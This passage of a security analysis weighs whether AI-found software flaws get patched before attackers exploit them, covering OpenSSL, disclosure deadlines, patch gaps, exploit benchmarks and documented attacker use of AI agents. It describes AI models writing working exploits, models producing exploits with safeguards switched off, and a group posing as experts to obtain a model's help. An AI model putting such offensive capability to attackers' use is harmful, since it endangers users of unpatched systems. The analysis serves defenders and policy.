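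The number of dangerous unfixed flaws is much harder to estimate. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss those fixes. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the findings to maintainers without an outside check, and some of these may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the company removed many duplicates from the November totals, which makes the growth in reports look smaller.

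What counts as a "real" finding also varies. Outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic, including duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. In the OSS-Scanner batch, curl's developers agreed that 41 of the 45 findings (91 percent) were real problems, but accepted only 11 percent as vulnerabilities. If other maintainers are as strict, many of the 4,458 findings are ordinary bugs.

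Even so, the backlog includes serious flaws. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 530 High and Critical flaws, of which maintainers had fixed 75, and another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity that Anthropic had not yet reported to maintainers. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon but called the low number so far "a genuine problem". In June, Schneier found the low number of patches strange and criticized the company for not releasing details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026).

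Many more candidate flaws have not reached maintainers. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 of them, and at least 28,000 had been neither checked by an outside firm nor sent to a maintainer. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report them.

Companies that fix their own software have moved faster. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox after testing Mythos. Customers of an Anthropic code-scanning product fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic largely attributes this to customers fixing their own code instead of relying on volunteers. The share of discovered flaws that they fixed is unknown. The figures suggest that organizations with paid staff and control over their code can fix flaws at scale, which is closer to Fort's premise than anything in the open-source figures.

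### Why an unfixed backlog is a risk

Attackers can still find and exploit a reported flaw until it is fixed. Reporting a flaw to its maintainer doesn't make it more dangerous, but a long queue gives attackers more flaws to find and more time to find them. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance each month of finding any particular flaw. The chance of finding at least one is about 10 percent if ten flaws wait for one month, and about 95 percent if 100 flaws wait for three months.

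A serious flaw can also go unnoticed in a long queue of minor ones, since nobody knows which reports matter until someone has assessed them. And an attacker who broke into a project's private tracker would get a list of unfixed flaws with working test programs. Faster discovery can therefore leave users worse off for a while, even if every finder is honest.

### Shorter disclosure deadlines

People who find a flaw usually give maintainers a deadline to fix it and publish the flaw once the deadline passes, whether or not a fix exists. The standard deadline has long been 90 days. In February, Fort wrote that this norm would have to change because it dated from a time when people found flaws at human speed.

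Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, changed its disclosure policy on November 13. Since 2021 it had allowed 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now publishes details 90 days after the report, even if no fix is ready. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich reasons that attackers are now more likely to find a flaw while it is still private. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

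Software makers objected that publishing unfixed flaws could help attackers while makers are still improving their processes. They also said that a strict deadline might push developers to fix a minor flaw before a worse one that has no deadline, and that makers who know they can't meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change.

Anthropic will disclose flaws sooner from January 1, 2027. Under *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), maintainers will have 30 days for High and Critical flaws and 45 days for others. The company also plans to give maintainers another 30 days on High and Critical reports that are already overdue, then publish them. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress, and the company says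 it will agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

OpenSSL's January release would not have met these terms. The High flaw took 44 days, exactly 30 plus the extension, but the Moderate flaw took 138 days, which exceeds even Project Zero's current limit. A shorter deadline may get flaws fixed sooner if a project has people available but gives them other priorities. If no one is available, the flaws become public before they are fixed.

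### Projects with fewer people

The January release was a favorable case because OpenSSL had paid developers and all twelve reports came from one company, which had checked them first and proposed patches. By the fall, OpenSSL was receiving more messages every week than AISLE had sent in the four months before that release.

A smaller project may have less to do for each flaw. If it supports only its latest version, twelve flaws need twelve repairs instead of 63. It may also attract fewer bad reports. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey which found that AI-generated junk affects large projects most and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern. This seems to contradict Stenberg's view that such reports have almost disappeared, but projects may differ, and he notes that some people call anything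 made with AI "slop".

But a small project may have nobody available to read even a few good reports. By November, maintainers had not responded to about 29 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported. On average, each of the 680 projects had received between seven and eight reports and released fewer than one fix. Some of the reports were recent, but the low number suggests that many projects can't fix reported flaws as OpenSSL did in January.

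More funding would help maintainers, but they have received little. Caswell praises Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds open-source infrastructure and has supported the OpenSSL Foundation, and says businesses should treat such support as part of their own resilience. During curl's pause in July, Stenberg kept supporting paying customers. This gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did. Anthropic offers free scanning and AI subscriptions to some maintainers and is working with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort reports. Free scanning adds to their workload unless someone also helps them assess the results.

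OpenSSL's experience applies best to projects that have paid staff or that receive a few well-prepared reports at a pace they have agreed to. A single volunteer could probably handle one report like AISLE's a month, with a test program and a patch attached. If a project's maintainer has stopped answering, even a perfect patch does not protect users until someone with the authority to release it does.

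## Whether fixes are installed before attackers use the flaws

A fix protects only the users who install it. Releasing it puts everyone else at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. This is the main weakness in the argument that defenders can patch first.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) use the term "patch gap" for the period when a fix is public but some systems still lack it. They argue that known flaws are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days because the patch leads attackers to the bug.

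### How many systems are still exposed

Suppose that every 30 days, a fix is installed on half of the systems that still lack it. After t days, the share still exposed is 0.5<sup>t/30</sup>, which is 93 percent on day 3 and 50 percent on day 30. An attacker with a working exploit on day 3 can use it against almost twice as many systems as one who needs 30 days to develop it.

| Half of the remaining systems update every | Exposed on day 1 | Day 3 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
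|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 91% | 74% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 30 days | 98% | 93% | 50% | 13% |
| 90 days | 99% | 98% | 79% | 50% |

Updating faster makes a large difference by day 30, but much less by day 3. To leave only 10 percent of systems exposed on day 3, half of those still exposed would have to update about every 22 hours, which in practice means automatic updates. Attackers who are already fast gain little from more speed. If half of the exposed systems update every 30 days, an attacker who needs three days finds 93 percent of systems still exposed, and one who needs three hours finds 99.7 percent.

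Real systems don't update at a steady rate, because some install fixes within hours and others never do. In June 2014, 300,000 servers still lacked the Heartbleed fix. If that number had halved every 30 days, it would have fallen to almost none in about a year and a half, but tens of thousands of devices were still vulnerable five years later.

Attackers need less time when the advisory is precise and the flaw is easy to exploit. They need more time if they have to find a second flaw to get past other protections, or if only a few products pass outside data to the flawed code. Defenders install fixes fastest where software updates itself, and more slowly where someone has to test the fix, schedule downtime or wait for a supplier to rebuild a product.

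### How the January fix spread downstream

Linux distributions quickly released fixes for CVE-2025-15467, January's High-severity flaw. AlmaLinux had corrected packages after one day and Mageia within three. Red Hat also fixed version 3.2.2, which two of its extended-support releases still use, so some users got a fix for a version that OpenSSL no longer supports.

Larger products took longer to fix. A public database that reproduces AlmaLinux's advisory also shows the flaw's full CVE record, updated on October 15. The record lists corrected builds for eight versions of OpenShift, Red Hat's platform for running applications. These were built between February 2 and March 10, 6 to 42 days after disclosure.

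SUSE sells many products that include OpenSSL. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-15467*, a vulnerability database entry, lists the flaw's status for 1,234 combinations of SUSE product and package. The flaw affected 967 of them. SUSE had fixed 736 of those and still listed the other 231, about a quarter, as affected. Many of SUSE's products are containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. Updating the computer that runs a container does not update the copy of OpenSSL inside it, so someone has to rebuild each container.

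Programs that carry their own copy of OpenSSL, such as Node.js, need separate updates, according to Datadog Security Labs' *OpenSSL January 2026 Security Update* (2026). Programs written in Go normally use Go's own TLS code and were not affected. Rust programs may use OpenSSL or another library, so their operators have to check each program.

Some industrial equipment may never get a fix. The October 15 CVE record lists a corrected version for fewer than 20 of the affected Siemens products. It lists none for about 100 others, including industrial routers, motor drives and control-room software. The record doesn't show whether an attacker could reach the flaw in each product, and Siemens may still release more fixes. But even when a fix exists, a factory that has to stop a production line to update a router may wait months to install it.

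### Which systems attackers could reach

Many systems with the flawed version were in little danger because attackers could not get data to the flawed code. Datadog's analysts judged that attackers were unlikely to be able to reach either of January's two most serious flaws on a system that used OpenSSL only for TLS connections. The flaw rated High mattered mainly for mail gateways and other software that decrypts CMS messages from untrusted senders.

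In *Potentially Critical RCE Vulnerability in OpenSSL*, Ofri Ouzan (2026) of the software security company JFrog examines which applications were vulnerable and lists seven OpenSSL functions and two command-line tools that could cause a program to run the flawed code. A developer can search a program for those names, which is easier than working out every kind of message it might receive.

Ouzan's list of January 28 was also more complete than OpenSSL's first advisory, which described the flaw as affecting only one type of CMS message. The list included a function for a second type, though the article, like the advisory, discussed only the first. OpenSSL added the second type in February, so an operator who searched for the function names would have found the problem about four weeks before the correction. The flaw's official description covered both types by May 7, the date of the last change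 shown in *CVE-2025-15467*, an entry published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

The share of systems at risk also depends on how many are reachable. If only one system in 100 decrypts CMS messages from strangers, then at the 30-day rate about 0.9 percent of all systems are both unpatched and reachable on day 3. Operators who know their systems are reachable can also update first. But checking this takes time, and a mistake can leave the most exposed system until last.

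### Crashes and compiler protections

When Datadog Security Labs fed an oversized value to a vulnerable copy of OpenSSL, a protection called a stack canary detected that the stack had changed and crashed the program, preventing a possible takeover. Datadog concluded that crashes were the most realistic danger from the January flaws, and it considered anything worse very unlikely for the flaw rated Moderate.

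Ouzan's team used the flaw rated High to run its own code within a day of disclosure, by calling the vulnerable function directly. Like AISLE, Ouzan thought a real attacker might need a second flaw to get past the usual protections.

Whoever compiles OpenSSL decides which of these protections to include. According to Datadog Security Labs, makers of embedded systems and security appliances sometimes leave some out. These devices are also often slow to get updates, so the systems that stay unpatched longest may also be the easiest to take over, which an average across all installations would not show.

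The distributions also rated the flaw differently. CVELogic lists it as unimportant for Debian, medium for Ubuntu, high for Red Hat and critical for SUSE. Each distribution rates flaws by its own standards and for its own software, so the ratings give an administrator who runs several distributions little help in deciding what to update first.

### Signs of real attacks

Cybersecurity Help's *Exploit for Stack-based buffer overflow in OpenSSL* (2026) catalogued a public exploit for the High-severity flaw on February 6, ten days after disclosure. At the 30-day rate, 79 percent of vulnerable systems would still have lacked the fix. Metadust, whose researcher Hamza had independently reported the Moderate-severity flaw, also published a demonstration of it.

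The main public records show no sign that anyone used the High flaw in a real attack. On March 19, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) classed the flaw as having a public demonstration but no active exploitation. CISA also keeps a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, to which it adds a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack. It normally notes the addition in the flaw's CVE record, and the October 15 version of this flaw's record has no such note. Appsecure, a security company, also lists the flaw as not actively exploited.

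Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-15467* listed an estimated chance of about 1 percent that someone would exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. The estimate came from a statistical model called EPSS and was higher than for about three quarters of all flaws, since attackers never use most flaws.

The lack of recorded attacks is stronger evidence that none happened when attacks would probably have been noticed. Suppose the chance that attackers would use the flaw widely was initially 20 percent, and that wide use would have had a 95 percent chance of being detected and reported by now. The lack of reports then lowers the chance of wide use to about 1 percent. If the chance of quiet use against a few targets was also 20 percent, but such use would have had only a 10 percent chance of being publicly detected, the lack of reports lowers that chance only to about 18 percent.

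So there was probably no mass attack, but the records provide little evidence about spying. A crashed mail gateway, for example, can look like an ordinary fault. *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), cites an older study in which zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw was disclosed.

Attackers might have ignored the flaw rated High even if nobody had installed the fix, because it was hard to exploit fully and reachable in relatively few products. So the lack of attacks also doesn't show that defenders prevented them by installing the fix quickly.

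### From disclosure to attack

Broader data show how fast attackers move when they do exploit a flaw. Lbath and colleagues examined flaws that CISA added to its catalog of exploited flaws within 90 days of their CVE record. The median time from record to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with 2026 covering records published up to mid-July.

At the 30-day rate, 89 to 95 percent of systems would still be exposed when CISA listed the typical flaw. Attacks may have started earlier, since CISA needs evidence of them before it adds an entry. But the median covers only flaws that attackers chose to use and that CISA heard about soon, so it doesn't show how quickly attackers would exploit a typical OpenSSL flaw.

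CISA listed 24 to 30 percent of each year's entries on or before the day of the CVE record. Installing published fixes faster would not have prevented the first attacks on these flaws, but it could have limited later attacks, after more attackers learned about them.

Mandiant, a security firm cited by Lbath and colleagues, found that in 2018 and 2019 the first observed attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch. The average fell to five days by 2023, and the estimate for 2025 is minus seven. A few attacks long before the patch can make the average negative even if most come after it. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the average is minus seven days.

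Most of Mandiant's decline also came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. Lbath and colleagues found no trend in CISA's listings since 2022, and they cite a finding by another security firm, VulnCheck, that the share of flaws exploited by the day of disclosure has stayed flat. In 2026, public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the CVE record, up from one to two days in 2020 to 2025. That figure excludes exploits that attackers keep to themselves.

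### From fix to installation

Installation usually takes weeks or months. Lbath and colleagues cite data on 8.4 million vulnerable machines, half of which had the fix after 27 days if the software updated silently and after 41 days if people updated it by hand. If the unpatched share of each group kept halving at that rate, 93 percent of the silently updated machines and 95 percent of the manually updated ones would still be exposed on day 3, compared with 10 percent and 22 percent on day 90. Silent updates of this kind therefore help a lot when attackers take months to use a flaw, but hardly at all when they take days.

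Companies can be even slower. A fix for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90 percent of a company's machines, which corresponds to half of the remaining machines updating about every 54 days or more. Verizon found that organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in 2025. According to Hive Security, Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches listed software flaws as the most common way into victims' systems, at 31 percent of breaches.

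AI that finds flaws adds to this work. Organizations published 89,749 CVE records between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The daily average rose from about 130 to about 295. No company uses all the software involved, and one update can fix many flaws, as OpenSSL's January update did. But administrators have more announcements to assess, and the time they spend on flaws that attackers can't reach delays fixes for reachable ones.

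Automation helps with some of this. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which software projects accepted 65 percent of automated security updates to the libraries they used, and only 3 percent of the updates broke the build. This supports installing fixes by default, at least where a brief failure would do little harm. A hospital or factory may reasonably want to test an update first, even if the chance of trouble is only 3 percent.

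### AI and published fixes

Attackers used to need time and specialist skill to work backward from a fix to an exploit, which gave defenders time to install the fix, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*. Xiao and colleagues tested how much of that time remains by giving Anthropic's Mythos Preview a set of known flaws, including 21 in Microsoft software. The model produced exploits for 18 of the 21, the first in 31 minutes, according to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*. An exploit took hours instead of weeks of expert work and cost less than $2,000.

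SecurityWeek reports a different number, 16 working exploits for Firefox and Windows, perhaps because it counts only those that reached a later stage. Anthropic's public models did worse than Mythos, but they also produced working exploits when their safeguards were off.

If an attacker who used to need three weeks now needs half a day, the share of systems still exposed at the 30-day rate rises from 62 to 99 percent, which gives the attacker about 1.6 times as many targets. Attackers gain little on flaws they already exploited within days.

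The reduced effort needed to write exploits may matter more than the increased speed. When each exploit took weeks of expert work, attackers had reason to ignore most published flaws and concentrate on the most valuable. Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the 21 flaws as "less likely" or "unlikely". Such ratings are partly forecasts of which flaws attackers will bother to exploit, so they may become less reliable as exploits get easier to write. An operator who puts off every fix with such a rating takes a greater risk than before.

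The experiment covered only part of an attack. A real attacker also has to find vulnerable targets and get the exploit to them, and most victims have other defenses. For January's High-severity flaw, finding a mail gateway that decrypted CMS messages and lacked the usual protections might have been harder than writing the exploit.

This may partly explain why attacks have not clearly sped up in CISA's data. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have absorbed the extra findings without slowing down, or that attackers may not yet use such AI at scale or in ways the catalogs capture. Anthropic had also restricted Mythos to selected partners, and a model with similar exploit-writing ability that anyone could download came out only about four months later, after the mid-July cutoff for CISA's figures. Those figures are good evidence that listed attacks had not sped up by then, but they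 can't show what happened once more people had access to such models.

### Fixes that attackers can see first

The race between attackers and users can start before maintainers announce a flaw. In open-source projects, the fix often appears in public code before the announcement, sometimes weeks before, according to *Silent Taint-Style Vulnerability Fixes Identification* (2024). An attacker who recognizes the fix can start writing an exploit while users have no advisory and perhaps no release to install.

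AISLE has studied this problem under the name "negative-day" vulnerabilities. In October 2026, Dmitrijs Trizna of AISLE published *Before the CVE*, which tested AI models to find the best way of spotting such flaws at scale from changes to open-source code. The technique could give an early start both to defenders preparing updates and to attackers writing exploits.

A small independent tool called Vulnerability Spoiler Alert shows that AI can already spot security fixes reasonably well before the flaws are disclosed. An AI model judges whether each change to a project's code fixes a vulnerability, which is much easier than judging whether a whole program contains one. *Negative-Days with Vulnerability Spoiler Alert* reports that the tool flagged 152 changes while watching ten projects for three months. Of these, 47 turned out to fix flaws with CVEs and 41 were false alarms. The tool spotted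 35 of the CVEs before disclosure, by two days on average and by 27 days in one case.

Slightly more than half of the flagged changes with a known outcome were real. An attacker can tolerate that error rate, because checking a false alarm only takes time. Even a two-day lead helps the attacker, since every user is still exposed when the attacker starts.

In August, Anil Madhavapeddy publicly proposed a fix for a flaw in a web library for the programming language OCaml. Within minutes, his own web server received requests that matched the bug (Madhavapeddy, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). These may have been attempts to use the flaw before the fix was installed, but they could also have been a coincidence, because automated scanners constantly look for flaws of this common type. He also found that his own AI agents could locate the flaw from a rough description, which is more worrying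 because it suggests that a vague advance notice could give away a flaw before any fix is public.

Open-source projects have started to adapt. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers now ask people to treat a bug they found with AI as already public, because someone else's AI can probably find it too. Three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks in October 2026, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

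Projects that support several versions may also fix a flaw in the newest code but miss an older version that people still run, which the researcher Roi Nisimi calls a backport gap. Bressers (2026) says in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* that finding such gaps used to be very hard and is now very easy. OpenSSL had to repair up to seven version lines in January. If a fix had been missing from any of them, attackers could have learned about the flaw from the fixes published for the others, while users of that version would have had nothing to install.

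OpenSSL and curl now deliberately accept some of this risk by fixing minor flaws in public before the next release. This is sensible for a flaw that can only crash a rarely used tool. It is riskier for a flaw rated Low because few programs use the affected function, as with January's OCB encryption flaw. Users of those programs could be exposed to anyone who reads the fix, and would have to wait for a release or apply the fix themselves.

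## Whether attackers have the same tools

An attacker who reads a fix early still has to build an attack from it, and one who wants an unknown flaw has to find it first. Kulveit thought the ability to find flaws was roughly symmetric, but an attacker who wants to match AISLE and then use the flaws needs several things:

| What an attacker needs | What AISLE's OpenSSL work shows about it |
|---|---|
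| A capable model | AISLE had no frontier model of its own, so access to one was probably not the barrier in 2025 |
| A system that directs the model and checks its output | A young company could build one |
| Money for computing | A start-up could afford it, though AISLE has not published the cost |
| Expertise | Little about novices, since AISLE's founders and researchers were specialists |
| A way to turn a flaw into a reliable attack | Very little, because AISLE's work ended with a report and a patch |

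While AISLE was searching OpenSSL in 2025, anyone could rent the leading models or download somewhat weaker ones. Fort says AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and got its best results with those from other companies. AISLE may have trained some of them further, as it did later, so an attacker might not have matched its results with a public model alone. But a criminal group or an intelligence agency could have obtained comparable models at the time.

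Lack of expertise was probably a bigger obstacle for attackers in 2025 than it is now. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. They worked at the company that built the model, so a novice elsewhere would have had a harder time. The security company Forescout found a similar trend in models that are easier to get. In 2025, 93 percent of the models it tested failed to write exploits, but in 2026 half of 50 models could do it on their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*.

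### AISLE's tests of small models

AISLE and Anthropic disagree about how much the model matters. AISLE's main evidence is Fort's tests of small, cheap models on the flaws that Anthropic showcased when it announced Mythos in April 2026.

He gave eight models the flawed function from the FreeBSD operating system, explained what it did and which value came from the network, and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including the cheapest, which cost 11 cents per million tokens (the words and parts of words a model processes). He then tried a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that depends on how the code compares numbers that are very far apart, and only one model recovered the whole chain of reasoning.

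A reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then ran the models on both versions of the function. The table shows how often each of six models was right in three runs, and the grade Fort gave each for a single answer about OpenBSD.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognized the repaired code as safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
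|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

In 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, the model reported a flaw that wasn't there. Some of the models may have found the real flaw partly because they tend to report a flaw whether or not the code has one.

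The main limit of the tests is that Fort gave the models the right function, often with a hint. He acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would do in an unaided search. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for citing the tests as if they showed that a cheap model could find the same flaws when given a large code base and a simple request.

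False alarms matter much more in a search of that kind. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 20 of them flawed, and a model flags all 20 along with 10 percent of the sound ones. Only 2 percent of its 1,018 reports are real. If each report takes half an hour to check, a defender who wants to find all 20 flaws has about 509 hours of work. An attacker who checks the reports in random order and stops at the first real flaw needs about 49 checks on average, or 24 hours. A poor filter therefore hurts defenders more, although the first real flaw an attacker finds may only crash the program.

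### Cheap models on whole code bases

Fort tried to answer the objection about hand-picked code with a second experiment. *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner called nano-analyzer, which AISLE has since released publicly. For each file, a cheap model writes a short security briefing, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings in several rounds. The model can't run the code or choose where to look next.

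AISLE ran the scanner on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code for ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE's staff examined the top 30 or 40 with the help of AI coding assistants and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating another that was about 26 years old. All of this, along with a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws, cost less than $100 in model fees. That figure excludes the time people spent building the scanner and checking its findings.

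The review rounds seem to have reduced false alarms but also weakened detection. GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly reported a flaw in the repaired function in all three earlier runs. Inside the scanner, it judged the repaired code correctly in all three runs, but it now found the original flaw in only two of three.

The scanner did much worse on OpenSSL. When AISLE tried it on the 15 OpenSSL flaws the company had found in 2025, the scanner reliably detected only a handful. Fort reported detailed results for the flaw it caught most reliably, which was January's Moderate-severity one. The strongest model found that flaw in all three runs, while the scanner's default model found it once. Fort concludes that this approach probably would not have reproduced AISLE's OpenSSL results as a whole.

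So a cheap model in a simple system was not enough for OpenSSL. AISLE had a better system, better models, or both, and an attacker can't get these by downloading nano-analyzer.

Some independent work supports Fort's emphasis on the system. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a search system, built on an open-source framework, that reproduced some of Anthropic's showcased findings and discovered new zero-days. The system used two commercial Claude models and GLM 5.1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The security company Vidoc's results depended more on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 missed it every time, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

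### The same system with a stronger model

Anthropic's system is simple. It gives the model a copy of the program on an isolated computer and a paragraph asking it, in effect, to find a vulnerability. The system starts each copy of the model on a different file, beginning with the files that an earlier run ranked as most promising. A final run checks whether each reported vulnerability is real and important.

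Money is not much of a barrier for attackers at this level. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD and got several dozen findings, at several hundred dollars each. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Anthropic repeats some tests with successive models, so its results also show what a stronger model adds. In one test, the models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits. In another, Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects. Mythos took full control of ten programs, and Opus 4.6 of none.

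AISLE's and Anthropic's results conflict less than their conclusions do, because AISLE mostly tested whether models could recognize flaws, while Anthropic's largest gains were in exploiting them. Fort accepts that building exploits may depend more on having a frontier model, but considers exploits less relevant to defenders. A result about recognizing flaws can't show that attackers have all the tools they need, because exploits are highly relevant to them.

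### Tests of exploit-writing

Researchers published two large tests of this skill in May 2026. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built *ExploitBench* (2026) from 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is given a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, and a program checks how far the model gets toward running code of its choice. *ExploitGym* (2026) uses 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source software, and gives the model two hours for each.

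*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on *ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym*. On *ExploitBench*, Mythos used 21 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. No other model did so in the standard setup, but GPT-5.5 did so with two flaws when it ran in a different system, so the surrounding system can matter for exploits too. On *ExploitGym*, Mythos succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

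Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, though Lee and Brumley verified the models' *ExploitBench* results. The *ExploitGym* figures come from a setup with some of the usual protections switched off, and even then Mythos succeeded on only 17 percent of the flaws. In both tests, the model received a known flaw and didn't have to find a victim, get past other defenses or avoid detection.

OpenAI went further in October 2026 and had a model both find and exploit flaws. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), the system reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote 948 exploits, each able to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per exploit. The system also wrote patches, which people reviewed before OpenAI reported the flaws.

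An attacker could stop after a handful of exploits instead of 948. But these exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine, so most attackers would first need another way to get in. OpenAI also used a model it had not yet released, so the figure is better evidence of what attackers may soon be able to afford than of what they could buy in October.

Finding a flaw can leave an attacker with much work to do. Attacking a real product through January's High-severity OpenSSL flaw would probably have required a second flaw. A model at the level of Mythos might work out the missing steps, but one that can only recognize the unchecked length behind the OpenSSL flaw would not.

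### Attackers known to have used AI to find flaws

By late November 2026, attackers had apparently used AI to find a zero-day in at least two well-documented cases. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first case in May. Criminals had planned to attack many systems at once through a flaw in a popular tool for managing servers. The flaw let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login step. Google worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw, and thinks this may have stopped the attack before it began.

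Google has high confidence that AI helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code looked model-written, with textbook-style explanations and an invented CVSS score. The flaw was also of a kind that models are good at finding. It was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust rather than a memory error, and fuzzing would rarely reveal it.

Amazon found the second case in September. An attacker had given a team of AI agents the addresses of university servers and told them to gain control, leaving them to choose the methods. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a program that researchers use to label medical scans. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that the agents could write files to one server after about 11 minutes and took full control of it in a later session. Amazon has moderate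 confidence that the attacker has links to China, but has not established that a government was involved.

This is direct evidence that attackers can run the whole sequence, from finding a flaw to using it. But the target was much easier than OpenSSL. MONAI Label requires no login by default, and the flaw was a missing check on where it saved uploaded files. Its latest release was from 2024. The maintainers added a fix to the source code on October 19, but a month later users still had no corrected release. CISA has since listed the flaw as exploited, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026). The case fits the argument that attackers gain most where software has no team like OpenSSL's behind it.

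The same agents also failed often. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, describes one attempt in which they took 148 actions over 16 hours without success. In another, they spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of login details. A company with people watching its network would have had a good chance of noticing either attempt. But such failures do the attacker little harm as long as nobody traces them.

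Other groups have been preparing for such work. Google reports that APT45, which it links to North Korea, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check exploits for them. A group associated with China posed as security experts to get a model's help in studying router software. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in November Google also described a system that exploited already patched flaws without human input. These cases show interest and growing skill, but not that the groups found new flaws.

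### Why secret use leaves little trace

Both zero-day cases became known partly because the attackers were careless. The criminals left a model's explanations in their code. The agents' operator left the control panel on the internet without a password, so Amazon could read the prompts and the agents' history.

An attacker can also look for flaws without the victim noticing, by downloading OpenSSL and searching it on a private computer. The first outside sign comes when the attacker uses a flaw. Even then, investigators may recover the exploit without learning whether a person or a model found the flaw. Companies that run closed models can watch for misuse, but nobody can monitor a downloaded model running on someone else's hardware.

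Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges that even its general counts of exploited zero-days may not include every case, so the two known cases of attackers finding flaws with AI may not be the only ones. If one in ten such operations comes to light, there have been about 20, but if only one in 200 does, there have been about 400. The known cases show that attackers have begun to use AI this way but tell us almost nothing about how often they do.

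### What exploit prices show

Exploit prices might reveal activity that investigators can't see. If AI had made valuable flaws easy to find, more people would be selling exploits and prices should have fallen. Vlcek argued in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* in July 2026 that they had risen. He puts the top price for an exploit at $1.5 million in 2016, $2.5 million in 2019 and $7 million to $9 million in 2026. The highest prices are for a set of exploits that takes over a modern smartphone without any action by the owner.

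Vlcek agrees that AI has made shallow flaws easy to find. But a flaw is worth most when only one party knows about it, and people who use the same public model tend to find the same flaws. In his view, AI has therefore made common findings worthless and rare ones more valuable. He calls it a tie when a defender uses the same model as the attacker, because both find the same flaws at the same time.

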